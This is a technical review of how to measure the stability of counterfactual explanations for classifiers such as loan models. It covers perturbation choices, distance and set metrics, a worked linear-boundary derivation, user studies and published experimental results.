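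Evidence on the link between robustness and fairness is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Ehyaei and co-workers in which robustness often implied fairness. They also describe an experiment by Slack and co-workers, who trained neural networks to give people outside a protected group counterfactuals that consistently required smaller changes. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, a 2026 paper with experiments on 36 datasets, found that aiming for robustness widened disparities between groups. It studied robustness to model changes, so the result does not directly apply to input perturbations, but it undermines the assumption that more robustness is always fairer.

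### When the model is erratic

A faithful explanation of an erratic model may have to be erratic too. Suppose the lender's network approves and rejects applicants in narrow alternating bands. Two similar applicants may then have different nearest counterfactuals, and an explainer that smoothed out the difference would hide how irregular the model is.

This objection is weaker for counterfactuals than for feature attributions, because any valid counterfactual is a true statement about the model, while a smoothed attribution may misdescribe it. In the original loan example, the explainer could give every rejected applicant the same target, such as an income of £60,000 and a debt of £5,000. These explanations would be true and perfectly stable, but the first applicant would have to cover a distance of 20.6 instead of 4.5. The conflict is therefore between stability and the claim that the counterfactual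 is the smallest change that works. Leofante and Potyka showed that this conflict is unavoidable for some models.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discussed the objection using an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise for different images. They thought the right explanation depends on its purpose. A developer debugging the classifier wants an exact account of how inputs lead to outputs, including the noise. Someone who wants to understand both the model and the phenomenon it models needs an explanation that focuses on what the model uses consistently. They suggested that this second kind of explanation may have to be more robust than the model.

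Hancox-Li partly disagrees about debugging. An unstable explanation may be enough to check that the model computes what its developers expect. But developers who want to improve the model also need explanations that reflect real patterns, so they know which features to build and what data to collect. Developers still have reason to see the raw instability first, because a counterfactual that changes sharply between near-identical inputs may indicate an irregular decision boundary or a poor search.

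Advice to loan applicants does not fit either purpose well. Applicants want the loan, not an account of the model's noise or the economics of lending. They care whether the advice works and how hard it is to follow, and a stability score does not measure either.

Wang and colleagues say that whether counterfactuals should stay consistent after slight changes to the input or vary to reflect them depends on the application. They give the example of a study of how climate change affects sea turtles, where one might want counterfactuals to be sensitive to small changes in temperature. Nest temperature determines the sex of sea turtle hatchlings, and a difference of a degree or two can shift the sex ratio. For their own method, they assume that the changes are unimportant, such as random noise.

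The turtle example is a better argument for choosing the perturbation carefully than for abandoning stability. A stable counterfactual can still vary with the input, as the nearest one does for the loan classifier. If one degree matters biologically, a tester should not treat it as negligible. Testers therefore need to know the subject well enough to decide which differences between inputs are trivial.

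### How people react to inconsistency

Jiang and colleagues found no user experiments on whether similar inputs should receive similar counterfactuals in the work they surveyed in 2024, although a lack of robustness could make counterfactuals harder to justify. Artelt and colleagues had earlier left open how people experience the unfairness of similar inputs receiving different counterfactuals, and whether local instability captures that experience.

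The closest experiment predates the survey, and its designers did not present it as a study of robustness. Warren and colleagues recruited 207 people to predict whether individuals in census data earned more than $50,000. In a training phase, participants saw the model's answers and explanations for 40 cases, which formed eight groups of five similar people. One condition gave each person an individual counterfactual. Another gave everyone in a group the same target values, and a third added a hint that the person belonged to a group. The individual and shared counterfactuals each changed two features, and their distances from the inputs did not differ significantly, so the comparison came close to separating the effect of consistency from the effect of the size of the change.

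| Average result | Individual targets | Shared targets | Shared targets with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 40 new cases | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Satisfaction with explanations (summed ratings) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust in the system (summed ratings) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

None of the overall differences between conditions was statistically significant. Warren and colleagues report significant trends in the order of the columns, but only the trust averages rise at each step. Participants were already about 80% accurate during training, which left little room for improvement. They were also judging other people's cases, so the study cannot show how an applicant would feel about getting advice that differs from a neighbour's.

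*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis, reports stronger reactions from interviews with 15 learning scientists who also teach. They rated the importance of consistent explanations at 3.66 out of 5 for a private tutor, 4.53 for a class teacher and 4.8 for a school principal. They then considered pairs of teaching assistants, and pairs of equally accurate models, that disagreed about a student. As the explanations diverged, the interviewees trusted fewer of the models, but their trust in the assistants stayed the same. This is evidence that experts mind inconsistency in models more than in people. However, the two models disagreed about one student, which is model multiplicity, and the explanations listed reasons for a prediction instead of proposing an altered input.

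People in other recent studies judged the quality of counterfactuals without comparing the advice given to similar people. Participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) rated explanations one at a time, in batches of 12 from a pool of 85. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), about 200 people rated qualities that included consistency, but feasibility and trust best predicted satisfaction.

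*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactuals that give a single value, counterfactuals that give an interval, feature importance scores, and no explanation. Only the interval counterfactuals significantly improved both understanding and trust over no explanation. Intervals might also make some instability harmless, because two similar applicants could receive the same interval even if their nearest counterfactuals were different points within it, though the experiment did not test such a case.

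## Running the measurement step by step

In their survey, Jiang and colleagues found that most studies of robustness to input changes address local instability, and they found no standard benchmark. These studies do not all compute local instability the same way. A tester has to choose the perturbation, the distance and the kind of average, among other things, and each choice can change the score even if the explainer stays the same.

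For an input $x$ and a target class $y'$, the local instability that Artelt and colleagues defined is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x \sim p_\epsilon(x)}\big[\,d\big(\mathrm{CF}(x,y'),\,\mathrm{CF}(\tilde x,\tilde y)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{CF}(x,y')$ is the counterfactual the explainer returns, $p_\epsilon(x)$ is the distribution from which the tester draws the perturbed copy $\tilde x$, and $d$ is the distance between the two counterfactuals. The target class $\tilde y$ for the copy is normally also $y'$. In practice, the tester draws a limited number of copies and averages the resulting distances.

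A straight boundary makes it possible to check the steps by hand. Suppose a classifier goes by the sign of $w \cdot x = 0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$, where the weight vector $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ has length 1. For the input $x = (-1,-1)$ the sum is −1.4, so the input lies in the negative class at a distance of 1.4 from the boundary. The nearest counterfactual in Euclidean distance is

$$c(x) = x - (w \cdot x)\,w = (-1,-1) + 1.4\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (-0.16,\,0.12)$$

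This point lies exactly on the boundary. Artelt and colleagues count boundary points as members of the target class.

### Fix everything except the input

The definition assumes that the explainer always returns the same counterfactual for the same input, but many explainers do not. Wang and colleagues list several sources of randomness, including the starting points of gradient searches and the selection step in genetic algorithms. The result can also depend on settings such as the step size, the stopping rule and the weight $\lambda$ between prediction loss and distance. A tester should hold all of these constant, along with the model's parameters and any reference data the explainer searches.

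Setting a random seed removes most of the randomness, but not always all of it. If the search takes one more step on the perturbed copy than on the original, it uses more random numbers, and every later draw differs. A useful baseline is therefore how far the counterfactual moves when the input does not change. Guidotti (2022) suggests this use for the instability metric in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, a survey and benchmark of counterfactual explainers. If two runs on the same input give counterfactuals that are 2.0 apart on average, and a perturbation raises the figure to 2.1, most of the instability comes from the search. It is better to report both figures than their difference, which would be misleading because movements in different directions do not simply add up.

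Whether to fix the seed depends on what the score is meant to measure. A fixed seed isolates the effect of the input. But if a lender's system uses a new seed for every applicant, their advice also varies with the seed, and a fixed-seed score understates how much it differs.

The tester also has to choose which inputs to explain. Artelt and colleagues used the test examples that the model had classified correctly, and Wang and colleagues used only correctly classified patients on their medical datasets. This keeps the model's mistakes out of the results, but it also leaves out people a model wrongly rejects, who may have the most use for an explanation.

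### Choose the perturbation

Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount to each feature. It can move the input in any direction and simplifies the mathematics, but it has no upper limit, so an occasional copy lands far from the input. The standard deviation determines how large the changes typically are. Artelt and colleagues often set it to 1 for every feature. On data scaled so that each feature has a standard deviation of 1, that would be as large as the typical difference between a person and the average, which is hard to call slight. Wang and colleagues scaled their medical data in this way and used four noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.1. Testing several levels also helps distinguish gradual changes in the explanation from jumps. If the counterfactual's movement shrinks in proportion to the noise, the explanation is changing gradually, whereas movement that stays large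 at the smallest noise level indicates a jump.

Bounded uniform noise shifts each feature by at most $\epsilon$ in either direction. Artelt and colleagues give two formulas for this distribution. The first uses limits of $\pm\epsilon$ for every feature, while the second uses multiples of the input's own values, so a feature with the value 0 would never change. Their theorem about uniform noise uses the fixed limits, which are the safer choice.

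With either kind of noise, the total shift grows with the number of features. Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ features has a typical length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The datasets that Leofante and Potyka used have between 7 and 58 features, so a standard deviation of 0.1 would typically shift inputs by about 0.26 with 7 features and 0.76 with 58. A tester who wants shifts of similar length across datasets can divide $\sigma$ by $\sqrt{d}$, or draw the copies from a ball of fixed radius, as in *CONFEX*.

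Masking sets some features to zero. Artelt and colleagues masked between one feature and half of them, picking them at random because they had no expert knowledge to guide the choice. Masking resembles missing data more than measurement error, and Jiang and colleagues treat missing values as a special case of input changes. The size of the shift depends on the masked value. In unscaled data, masking an income of £40,000 changes it to £0. If the tester has first centred each feature on its mean, masking changes the income to the average.

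Instead of adding artificial noise, the tester can compare each input with a real neighbour. Guidotti uses the closest example in the dataset that receives the same decision, and *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) does the same. Like the 2018 sample estimator, this method suits data with categories such as marital status, but the tester cannot control the size of the shift. Where the data is sparse, the closest example may be quite different from the input, and it is then unclear whether the two counterfactuals should be similar.

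The choice between these options should depend on the reason for the test. If the concern is measurement error, the noise should match the known precision of each feature, for example £500 for income and £50 for debt. If the concern is that similar people get different advice, real neighbours are more suitable.

### Decide what happens when the class changes

A perturbed copy may cross the boundary and so already have the outcome that the counterfactual was supposed to achieve. In the example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the input into the positive class about 8% of the time.

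If the model puts the copy in a different class from the original input, Artelt and colleagues ask the explainer for a counterfactual in the original class. Every copy then contributes to the score. For a straight boundary, reversing the target does no harm because the formula for $c(x)$ gives the nearest boundary point from either side.

The reversal can distort the score with other explainers. Suppose an explainer places its counterfactuals 0.5 beyond the boundary as a safety margin. The original input's counterfactual is 0.5 inside the positive class, while a perturbed copy that has crossed the boundary gets one 0.5 inside the negative class. The two counterfactuals are at least 1 apart, however small the perturbation. The gap may be wider for plausible counterfactuals, since each has to lie where its own class is dense.

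Leofante and Potyka instead sample copies of the same class as the input. Wang and colleagues also restrict their definition to copies with the same prediction, and Jiang and colleagues make this a condition of robustness to input changes. The restriction fits the practical question better, because an applicant whom the model approves doesn't need advice on how to be approved. For inputs close to the boundary, however, the tester may have to discard nearly half of the copies. The rest mostly lie farther from the boundary than the input does, so they no longer represent the noise the tester set out to study. Reporting the share of discarded copies lets readers judge how much this matters.

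With more than two classes, the tester also has to fix the target class. Otherwise the explainer could move an input to class B and its perturbed copy to class C. For such problems, Artelt and colleagues picked a random target class other than the original, and their definition uses the same target for the copy unless the copy's class has changed.

### Compare counterfactual points or recommended changes

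A lender can tell an applicant to reach an income of £42,000 and a debt of £6,000, or to earn £2,000 more and pay off £4,000. The two statements describe the same counterfactual, but they respond differently to a shift in the input. In the straight-boundary example, each of the following shifts has a length of 0.1:

| Shift of the input | Counterfactual | Movement of the counterfactual | Recommended change | Movement of the recommended change |
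|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−0.16, 0.12) | – | (0.84, 1.12) | – |
| (0.08, −0.06) | (−0.08, 0.06) | 0.1 | (0.84, 1.12) | 0 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | (−0.16, 0.12) | 0 | (0.78, 1.04) | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0) | (−0.096, 0.072) | 0.08 | (0.804, 1.072) | 0.06 |

The shift (0.08, −0.06) runs parallel to the boundary, so the counterfactual moves along with the input and the person still has to make the same change. The shift (0.06, 0.08) points straight at the boundary, so the counterfactual stays in place and the person needs a smaller change. Any other shift combines these two directions. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the two movements add up to the square of the shift's length, as in the last row, where 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.1².

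Artelt and colleagues define local instability by comparing counterfactual points, and Leofante and Potyka also compare points. Wang and colleagues base their scores on points too, but they argue for their own method's robustness in terms of recommended changes. They reason that a person whose input is slightly perturbed can usually follow the same advice, unless the perturbation makes the goal harder to reach or makes a smaller change sufficient.

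The wording that users will see is a good guide to whether to compare counterfactual points or recommended changes. The tester should compare points if the lender states a target, but recommended changes are closer to what applicants read if the lender states amounts to add or pay off. The choice hardly matters for large jumps. The recommended change is the counterfactual minus the input, so the distances that the two move can differ by at most the size of the input shift. If a shift of 0.1 makes the counterfactual jump by 5, the recommended change moves by between 4.9 and 5.1. The two measures disagree mainly about small movements, which make up most of the score when the explainer is stable.

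The two measures also give perfect scores to different trivial explainers. If an explainer returns the same counterfactual point for every input, it is perfectly stable only when points are compared, because the recommended changes differ by exactly as much as the inputs do. An explainer that recommends the same change for every input gets a perfect score when changes are compared, even if that change leaves many inputs short of the decision boundary.

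### The expected movement for a straight boundary

Artelt and colleagues worked out local instability exactly for a linear classifier with $d$ features, using the squared Euclidean distance between nearest counterfactuals. The derivation takes only a few lines. Let $\delta$ be the noise, so the perturbed copy is $x + \delta$, and let $w$ have length 1. Applying the formula for the nearest counterfactual twice and subtracting gives

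$$c(x+\delta) - c(x) = \delta - (w\cdot\delta)\,w$$

The input $x$ has dropped out. What remains is the noise minus its component perpendicular to the boundary. The squared length of this vector is

$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2(w\cdot\delta)^2 + (w\cdot\delta)^2\|w\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 - (w\cdot\delta)^2$$

because $\|w\| = 1$. Now let each component of $\delta$ be independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of $\|\delta\|^2$ is the sum of $d$ variances, which is $d$. The expected value of $(w\cdot\delta)^2$ is the variance of a weighted sum of independent terms, $w_1^2 + \dots + w_d^2$, which is 1. Therefore

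$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c(x+\delta) - c(x)\|^2 = d - 1$$

for every input and every set of weights. In the two-feature example the value is 1, and it would still be 1 if the input were a hundred times farther from the boundary.

The same algebra applies to recommended changes, which Artelt and colleagues do not consider. The recommended change is $c(x) - x = -(w\cdot x)\,w$, so noise alters it by $-(w\cdot\delta)\,w$. The squared length of this alteration is $(w\cdot\delta)^2$, which has an expected value of 1 in any number of dimensions. For a linear classifier with 100 features, a tester would report 99 when comparing points and 1 when comparing recommended changes.

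These results include copies that cross the boundary. Excluding them does not change the value for points, because whether a copy crosses depends only on the noise perpendicular to the boundary, and the counterfactual moves only with the noise parallel to it. For recommended changes, keeping only copies of the same class lowers the expected value from 1 to about 0.77 when the input is at a distance of 1.4.

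If the noise has a different variance in each feature, with the variances on the diagonal of a matrix $\Sigma$, the result for points becomes

$$\operatorname{trace}(\Sigma) - w^\top \Sigma\, w$$

and the weights matter again. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first feature and 0.1 in the second. The expected squared movement is then 0.64 for $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, but 0.37 for $w = (0.8, 0.6)$.

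Uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has a variance of $\epsilon^2/3$ per feature instead of 1, so the expected squared movement is $\epsilon^2(d-1)/3$ for counterfactual points and $\epsilon^2/3$ for recommended changes.

Much of the growth with $d$ that Artelt and colleagues call a "curse of dimensionality" comes from the noise, although the formula is correct. Unit Gaussian noise in $d$ features has an expected squared length of $d$, so the counterfactual's share of the movement is $(d-1)/d$. This share is 0.5 for two features and 0.99 for 100, and it never reaches 1. Raw scores from a dataset with many features and one with few are therefore comparable only if the tester has adjusted the noise or divided each score by the noise's length.

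Artelt and colleagues also derive limits on how often large movements occur. They use Markov's inequality, by which a quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold $t$ with a probability of at most its mean divided by $t$. For unit Gaussian noise the limit is $(d-1)/t$. For uniform noise it should be

$$P\big(\|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\|^2 \ge t\big) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon^2(d-1)}{3\,t}$$

The published version, Corollary 7, and its proof have the threshold, $\delta$, in the numerator instead. With ten features and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the mean squared movement is 0.03. The misprinted formula would limit the probability of exceeding 0.02 to 0.0006. That cannot be right, because the squared movement is never more than 0.1 here, and values above 0.02 that rare could not raise the average to 0.03. The corrected formula gives a limit above 1 for that threshold, which excludes nothing, and a limit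 of 0.5 for a threshold of 0.06.

The linear result is also good for checking the code before running it on a neural network. With a linear classifier, an exact explainer, ten features and unit Gaussian noise, the average squared movement over 1,000 copies should be close to 9. The standard error is about 0.13, so a result below 8.6 or above 9.4 almost certainly means there is a mistake in the noise, the scaling or the distance.

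### Choose a distance

The theorem uses squared Euclidean distance, but Artelt and colleagues report Manhattan distance in their experiments, and Leofante and Potyka report both Manhattan and plain Euclidean distance. These numbers are not interchangeable. Squaring shrinks movements below 1 and enlarges those above 1, so a few large movements dominate the average. Taking the square root of that average does not give the average distance. In the two-feature example, the expected squared movement is 1, but the expected movement is about 0.80.

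Manhattan distance also makes the measured stability depend on the weights. For $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, the counterfactual moves along the direction (0.8, −0.6), where a Euclidean distance of 1 is a Manhattan distance of 1.4. For $w = (1, 0)$, it moves along a single axis, and the two distances agree. The linear classifier with $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ would therefore look 40% less stable than the one with $w = (1, 0)$, although the two differ only by a rotation.

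Data with categories need a mixed distance. Guidotti uses

$$d(a,b) = \frac{1}{m_{\text{con}}}\sum_{i \in \text{con}} \frac{|a_i - b_i|}{\mathrm{MAD}_i} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{cat}}}\sum_{i \in \text{cat}} \mathbb{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

where $m_{\text{con}}$ and $m_{\text{cat}}$ are the numbers of continuous and categorical features, MAD is the median absolute deviation, and the last term counts the categories that differ. In the Adult census data, which have four continuous and eight categorical features in this benchmark, changing one category adds 0.125 and changing one continuous feature by its median absolute deviation adds 0.25. Someone who changes marital status therefore moves half as far as someone whose working hours change by a typical amount, and a tester may not find that reasonable. A practical problem arises when more than half of the examples share the same value in a feature,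 because the deviation is then 0 and the formula divides by zero. Guidotti tried several other combinations of distances and obtained comparable results.

The distance used in the score can differ from the one the explainer minimises. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2023) notes that the explainers compared in its own evaluation may each use a different distance. A comparison needs a single distance for all of them, but that distance may favour explainers designed around it. Reporting two distances, as Leofante and Potyka do, shows whether the ranking depends on the choice.

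### Compare sets of counterfactuals

Some explainers return several counterfactuals for each input, in no particular order, so the tester has to decide which ones to compare. Leofante and Potyka match each counterfactual with the closest one in the other set. They then either average the distances or take the largest. For two sets $S_1$ and $S_2$, the average set distance is

$$D_{\text{avg}}(S_1,S_2) = \frac{1}{2|S_1|}\sum_{c_1 \in S_1}\min_{c_2 \in S_2} d(c_1,c_2) + \frac{1}{2|S_2|}\sum_{c_2 \in S_2}\min_{c_1 \in S_1} d(c_2,c_1)$$

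and the maximum set distance is

$$D_{\max}(S_1,S_2) = \frac{1}{2}\Big(\max_{c_1 \in S_1}\min_{c_2 \in S_2} d(c_1,c_2) + \max_{c_2 \in S_2}\min_{c_1 \in S_1} d(c_2,c_1)\Big)$$

Suppose four of five counterfactuals reappear exactly after the perturbation, and the fifth moves by 10 but stays more than 10 away from the other four. The average set distance is 2 and the maximum is 10. The average suits users who will look at the whole list. The maximum is better if a user might have chosen the option that moved. The maximum is never smaller than the average, so a low maximum guarantees a low average.

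Both formulas compare the sets in both directions because a single direction can miss a difference. If the second set contains all the counterfactuals of the first plus a new one at a distance of 10 from the nearest of them, every member of the first set has an exact match, and only the reverse direction reveals the addition. The maximum set distance is then 5 because the formula averages the two directions, whereas the Hausdorff distance takes the larger one and would be 10. Wang and colleagues use a modified Hausdorff distance, which averages the distances between matches in each direction and then takes the larger average.

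When each set has only one member, both of Leofante and Potyka's set distances equal the ordinary distance between the two points, so a tester can use them to compare an explainer that returns one counterfactual with one that returns several. The comparison is still uneven when the sets differ in size, because a larger set offers more chances of a close match. To address this, Wang and colleagues ran most of the single-counterfactual explainers once for each counterfactual their own method had returned. However, repeated runs bring the search's randomness back into the score.

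Guidotti's instability metric treats sets differently. Let $\bar x$ be the closest example to $x$ that receives the same decision, and let $C$ and $\bar C$ be the sets of counterfactuals for $x$ and $\bar x$. The metric is

$$\mathrm{inst}_{x,\bar x} = \frac{1}{1 + d(x,\bar x)}\cdot\frac{1}{|C|\,|\bar C|}\sum_{x' \in C}\sum_{x'' \in \bar C} d(x',x'')$$

The double sum averages the distances between all pairs, not just the closest matches. This makes no difference for single counterfactuals, but for sets it gives an explainer a worse score for offering more varied options, even if it returns the same options every time. Suppose the explainer gives the loan applicant two options, an income of £40,000 with a £5,000 debt and an income of £50,000 with a £10,000 debt, and returns the same two on a second run. Both set distances of Leofante and Potyka are 0, but the average Euclidean distance over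 all pairs is 5.6 (in thousands of pounds), because half of the pairs compare one option with the other.

The factor in front lowers the score when the neighbour is far away, presumably because less similar people may reasonably get less similar advice. The discount is mild and does not turn the metric into a ratio of the counterfactual's movement to the input's. If a single counterfactual moves exactly as far as the input, that ratio is always 1, but the score is 0.1/1.1 ≈ 0.091 for a neighbour 0.1 away and about 0.0099 for a neighbour 0.01 away. For close neighbours the metric is practically the distance between the counterfactuals, so datasets with closely packed examples will tend to get lower scores.

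### Combine the measurements

The tester now has a distance for each perturbed copy of each input and has to reduce these to a few numbers. It is best to summarize the distances for each input first, since an overall average can hide a small group of people with very unstable explanations.

Local instability is a mean. Suppose that for one input, 19 of 20 copies move the counterfactual by 0.1 and the last moves it by 5. The mean is 0.345, a distance that none of the copies produced. The median of 0.1 does not reflect the jump, and the maximum of 5 does not show that it is rare. Artelt and colleagues define their measure as an expected value but report medians in their experiments, so when the distances are skewed, their published figures do not estimate the quantity they define. Reporting both the mean and the maximum shows readers that the counterfactual jumped and roughly how much the jump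 contributed to the mean.

The mean becomes more reliable as the number of copies increases. Leofante and Potyka repeat their protocol three times for each input and report averages with standard deviations. In the linear test case with ten features, three copies would give a standard error of about 2.4 on an expected value of 9. Pooling many inputs reduces this error. Three repeats can therefore be enough to compare explainers over a whole dataset, but they are too few to judge the explanation one person received.

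A tester can also divide each movement by the size of the shift, as in the 2018 estimators. The resulting ratios are comparable across noise levels and numbers of features as long as the explanation changes gradually. When the counterfactual jumps, the ratio grows without limit as the shift shrinks. The same happens with the gradients of ReLU networks. The tester therefore has to report the size of the shift with the ratio.

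*CONFEX* instead divides the movement by the cost of the original counterfactual. In the straight-boundary example, a movement of 0.1 with a cost of 1.4 gives a sensitivity of 0.07. This expresses the movement as a share of the effort the person faces. But an explainer whose counterfactuals have twice the cost gets half the sensitivity for the same movement, so it scores better because its counterfactuals require more effort.

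Leofante and Potyka turn the ratio into a requirement. An explainer $E$ is $(\epsilon, k)$-robust if, for all inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ that have the same class and satisfy $d(x_1,x_2) < \epsilon$,

$$D_{\max}\big(E(x_1),\,E(x_2)\big) \le k \cdot d(x_1,x_2)$$

Here $\epsilon$ sets how similar two inputs must be for the requirement to apply, and $k$ limits how far apart their counterfactuals may be relative to the distance between the inputs. The same $\epsilon$ and $k$ must work for every input, unlike the local constants of the 2018 definition. With Euclidean distance and a straight boundary, the nearest counterfactual satisfies the requirement with $k = 1$ for any $\epsilon$, but not with any smaller $k$.

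Sampling pairs of inputs can disprove $(\epsilon, k)$-robustness, since one pair with too large a ratio shows that the explainer fails, but it cannot prove robustness, because pairs outside the sample could still violate it. For some models, an explainer that returns only the nearest counterfactual fails for every choice of $\epsilon$ and $k$.

The published procedures combine these choices in different ways:

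| Procedure | Perturbed input | If the class changes | Distance between explanations | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artelt and colleagues | Gaussian noise or masked features | Reverse the target | Manhattan | Median |
| Leofante and Potyka | Gaussian noise | Use only inputs of the same class | Average and maximum set distance, with Manhattan and Euclidean versions | Mean and standard deviation |
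| Wang and colleagues | Gaussian noise at four levels | Definition excludes such inputs | Modified Hausdorff, based on Euclidean distance | Expected value in the definition |
| Guidotti | Closest real example | Use only examples with the same decision | Mean over all pairs, in a mixed distance | Mean, after a discount for distant neighbours |

Each row measures a different quantity, so a score of 0.2 from one procedure can't be compared with a score of 0.3 from another. To compare explainers, a tester has to run them all through the same procedure.

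### Report validity and cost beside the score

Laugel and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* that a stability score alone cannot detect an explainer that returns the same counterfactual for every input. Checking validity detects the problem if that counterfactual fails to change the decision, and measuring its distance from the input detects it if the counterfactual is valid but far away.

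Leofante and Potyka report validity together with the average distance from the input to the counterfactuals in the set, which they call $k$-distance. Guidotti reports both the distance and the share of features that the counterfactual changes. Two explainers may produce counterfactuals at the same distance even though one changes a single feature and the other changes all of them.

Cost also affects how high the instability score can go. Artelt and colleagues prove that if a perturbation shifts the input by at most $\epsilon$, the nearest counterfactuals $c$ and $\tilde c$ of the input and its copy satisfy

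$$\|c - \tilde c\| \le 2\epsilon + 2\,\|x - c\|$$

If the copy keeps its class, the original counterfactual is also valid for the copy and lies within $\epsilon + \|x - c\|$ of it. The copy's own nearest counterfactual cannot be farther away than that, so the two counterfactuals are at most twice this distance apart. This limit is loose. In the straight-boundary example with a shift of 0.1, it is 3.0, but the counterfactual can move by only 0.1. Still, the limit means that inputs close to the boundary cannot produce large scores with an exact explainer. A dataset with many such inputs may look stable for that reason alone, and readers can recognise this only if the tester reports the distance between inputs and their counterfactuals.

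The tester needs a rule for pairs where the explainer doesn't find counterfactuals for both an input and its copy, because these pairs have no distance to measure. Leaving them out without saying so favours explainers that fail on difficult inputs. *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* omits three explainers from its instability plot because in many cases they did not return counterfactuals for both of the similar inputs. Guidotti separately reports the share of requested counterfactuals that each explainer returned. A tester who wants to keep unreliable explainers in the comparison can compute the scores on the inputs where every explainer succeeded and state how many inputs that leaves. The scores then all refer to the same inputs, but they may be too favourable to every explainer because those inputs are probably easier than average.

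## What measurements on trained models have found

Few researchers have measured how far counterfactuals move when the input changes, and most of those who have were testing their own explainer. They used small models, and most of their data are tables with 4 to 64 features.

### Nearest and plausible counterfactuals

Artelt and colleagues compared nearest counterfactuals with plausible ones on three kinds of classifier. Softmax regression separates the classes with straight boundaries. A decision tree, limited to seven levels, sorts inputs by thresholds on single features. Generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ) learns prototypes, three per class in this study, and assigns an input to the class of the closest one. None of these models has hidden layers, and Artelt and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work.

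The experiments used four-fold cross-validation, in which each quarter of the data serves once as the test set, and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 1 to every feature. The table gives the median Manhattan distance between an input's counterfactual and the counterfactual of the input's noisy copy.

| Data | Counterfactual | Softmax regression | Decision tree | GLVQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Nearest | 10.16 | 9.25 | 9.95 |
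| | Plausible | 1.87 | 2.42 | 1.74 |
| Breast cancer | Nearest | 24.04 | 24.05 | 23.34 |
| | Plausible | 22.48 | 23.11 | 21.42 |
| Handwritten digits | Nearest | 53.71 | 56.56 | 57.66 |
| | Plausible | 48.78 | 49.40 | 49.46 |

Plausible counterfactuals moved less in all nine comparisons. They moved 74% to 83% less on the wine data, but only 4% to 14% less on the other two datasets.

The noise was large, with an expected Manhattan length of about 0.8 per feature, or 10.4 for the 13 wine features, 23.9 for the 30 breast cancer features and 51.1 for the 64 pixels of a digit. The median distance that the nearest counterfactuals moved was between 0.9 and 1.1 times the length of the noise. A straight boundary in many dimensions would produce the same result, so these medians are not evidence that small shifts in the input cause large jumps in the counterfactual. They don't rule out such jumps either,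 because jumps in a minority of cases may barely change the median.

Preprocessing may explain why plausibility helped so much more on the wine data. Artelt and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the breast cancer data to five dimensions, each a weighted combination of the original features. Noise in the other 25 directions does not affect the classifier, so an explainer that keeps changes small would leave it in place. That noise alone has an expected Manhattan length of up to 21.9, and the plausible counterfactuals moved by 21.4 to 23.1. If the density estimate also used the reduced data, nearly all of this movement was noise in those directions. The wine data were not reduced, so the density constraint could limit movement in every direction. This explanation works less well for the digits, which kept 40 dimensions, because the same calculation gives about 31 and the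 observed movement was 49.

When Artelt and colleagues masked features instead of adding noise, plausible counterfactuals again moved less, even with half of the features set to zero. In another experiment, they increased the number of features in artificial data with two overlapping clusters. The counterfactuals of decision trees and GLVQ models moved farther as the number grew, but the noise also moved the inputs farther, so this is weak evidence of greater sensitivity.

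The reported results do not include how far the counterfactuals were from the inputs, so it is unclear how much harder the plausible counterfactuals would be to reach.

### Sets of counterfactuals for small neural networks

Leofante and Potyka trained a neural network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons on each of five datasets, after scaling every feature to between 0 and 1. They then compared DiCE with their own explainer, limiting both to five counterfactuals per input.

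The explainer starts from training examples that the network puts in the other class. It keeps the closest 50 or 1,000, depending on the dataset, and discards any that lie in nearly the same direction from the input as a closer one. It then searches the line between the input and each remaining example for the point where the class changes, halving the interval until it is at most 0.1 long. Returning several counterfactuals should improve robustness because the one that was nearest before a small shift in the input can remain in the set afterwards.

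The table shows their results in Manhattan distance for the three datasets in the main text, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Quantity | Their explainer | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Average set distance | 0.21 ± 0.20 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |
| | Maximum set distance | 0.51 ± 0.44 | 0.66 ± 0.25 |
| | Distance from the input | 1.13 ± 0.43 | 1.83 ± 0.35 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | Average set distance | 0.16 ± 0.12 | Misprint |
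| | Maximum set distance | 0.33 ± 0.24 | 0.47 ± 0.24 |
| | Distance from the input | 0.62 ± 0.23 | 1.26 ± 0.22 |
| Online news | Average set distance | 0.88 ± 0.78 | 1.73 ± 0.72 |
| | Maximum set distance | 1.94 ± 1.41 | 2.59 ± 1.00 |
| | Distance from the input | 2.70 ± 0.97 | 3.59 ± 0.78 |

For nitrogen dioxide, the paper reports an average set distance of 0.87 ± 0.16 for DiCE, which cannot be right because the maximum is 0.47. The row directly above lists the same figures as DiCE's diversity score, so someone probably copied them into the wrong row. DiCE's average set distance was 0.27 on a separate set of inputs that Leofante and Potyka used for tuning.

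The largest gap was on Spambase, a collection of emails, where the average set distance was 0.50 ± 0.23 for the proposed explainer and 4.20 ± 1.52 for DiCE. Spambase was also the only dataset where some of DiCE's counterfactuals were invalid.

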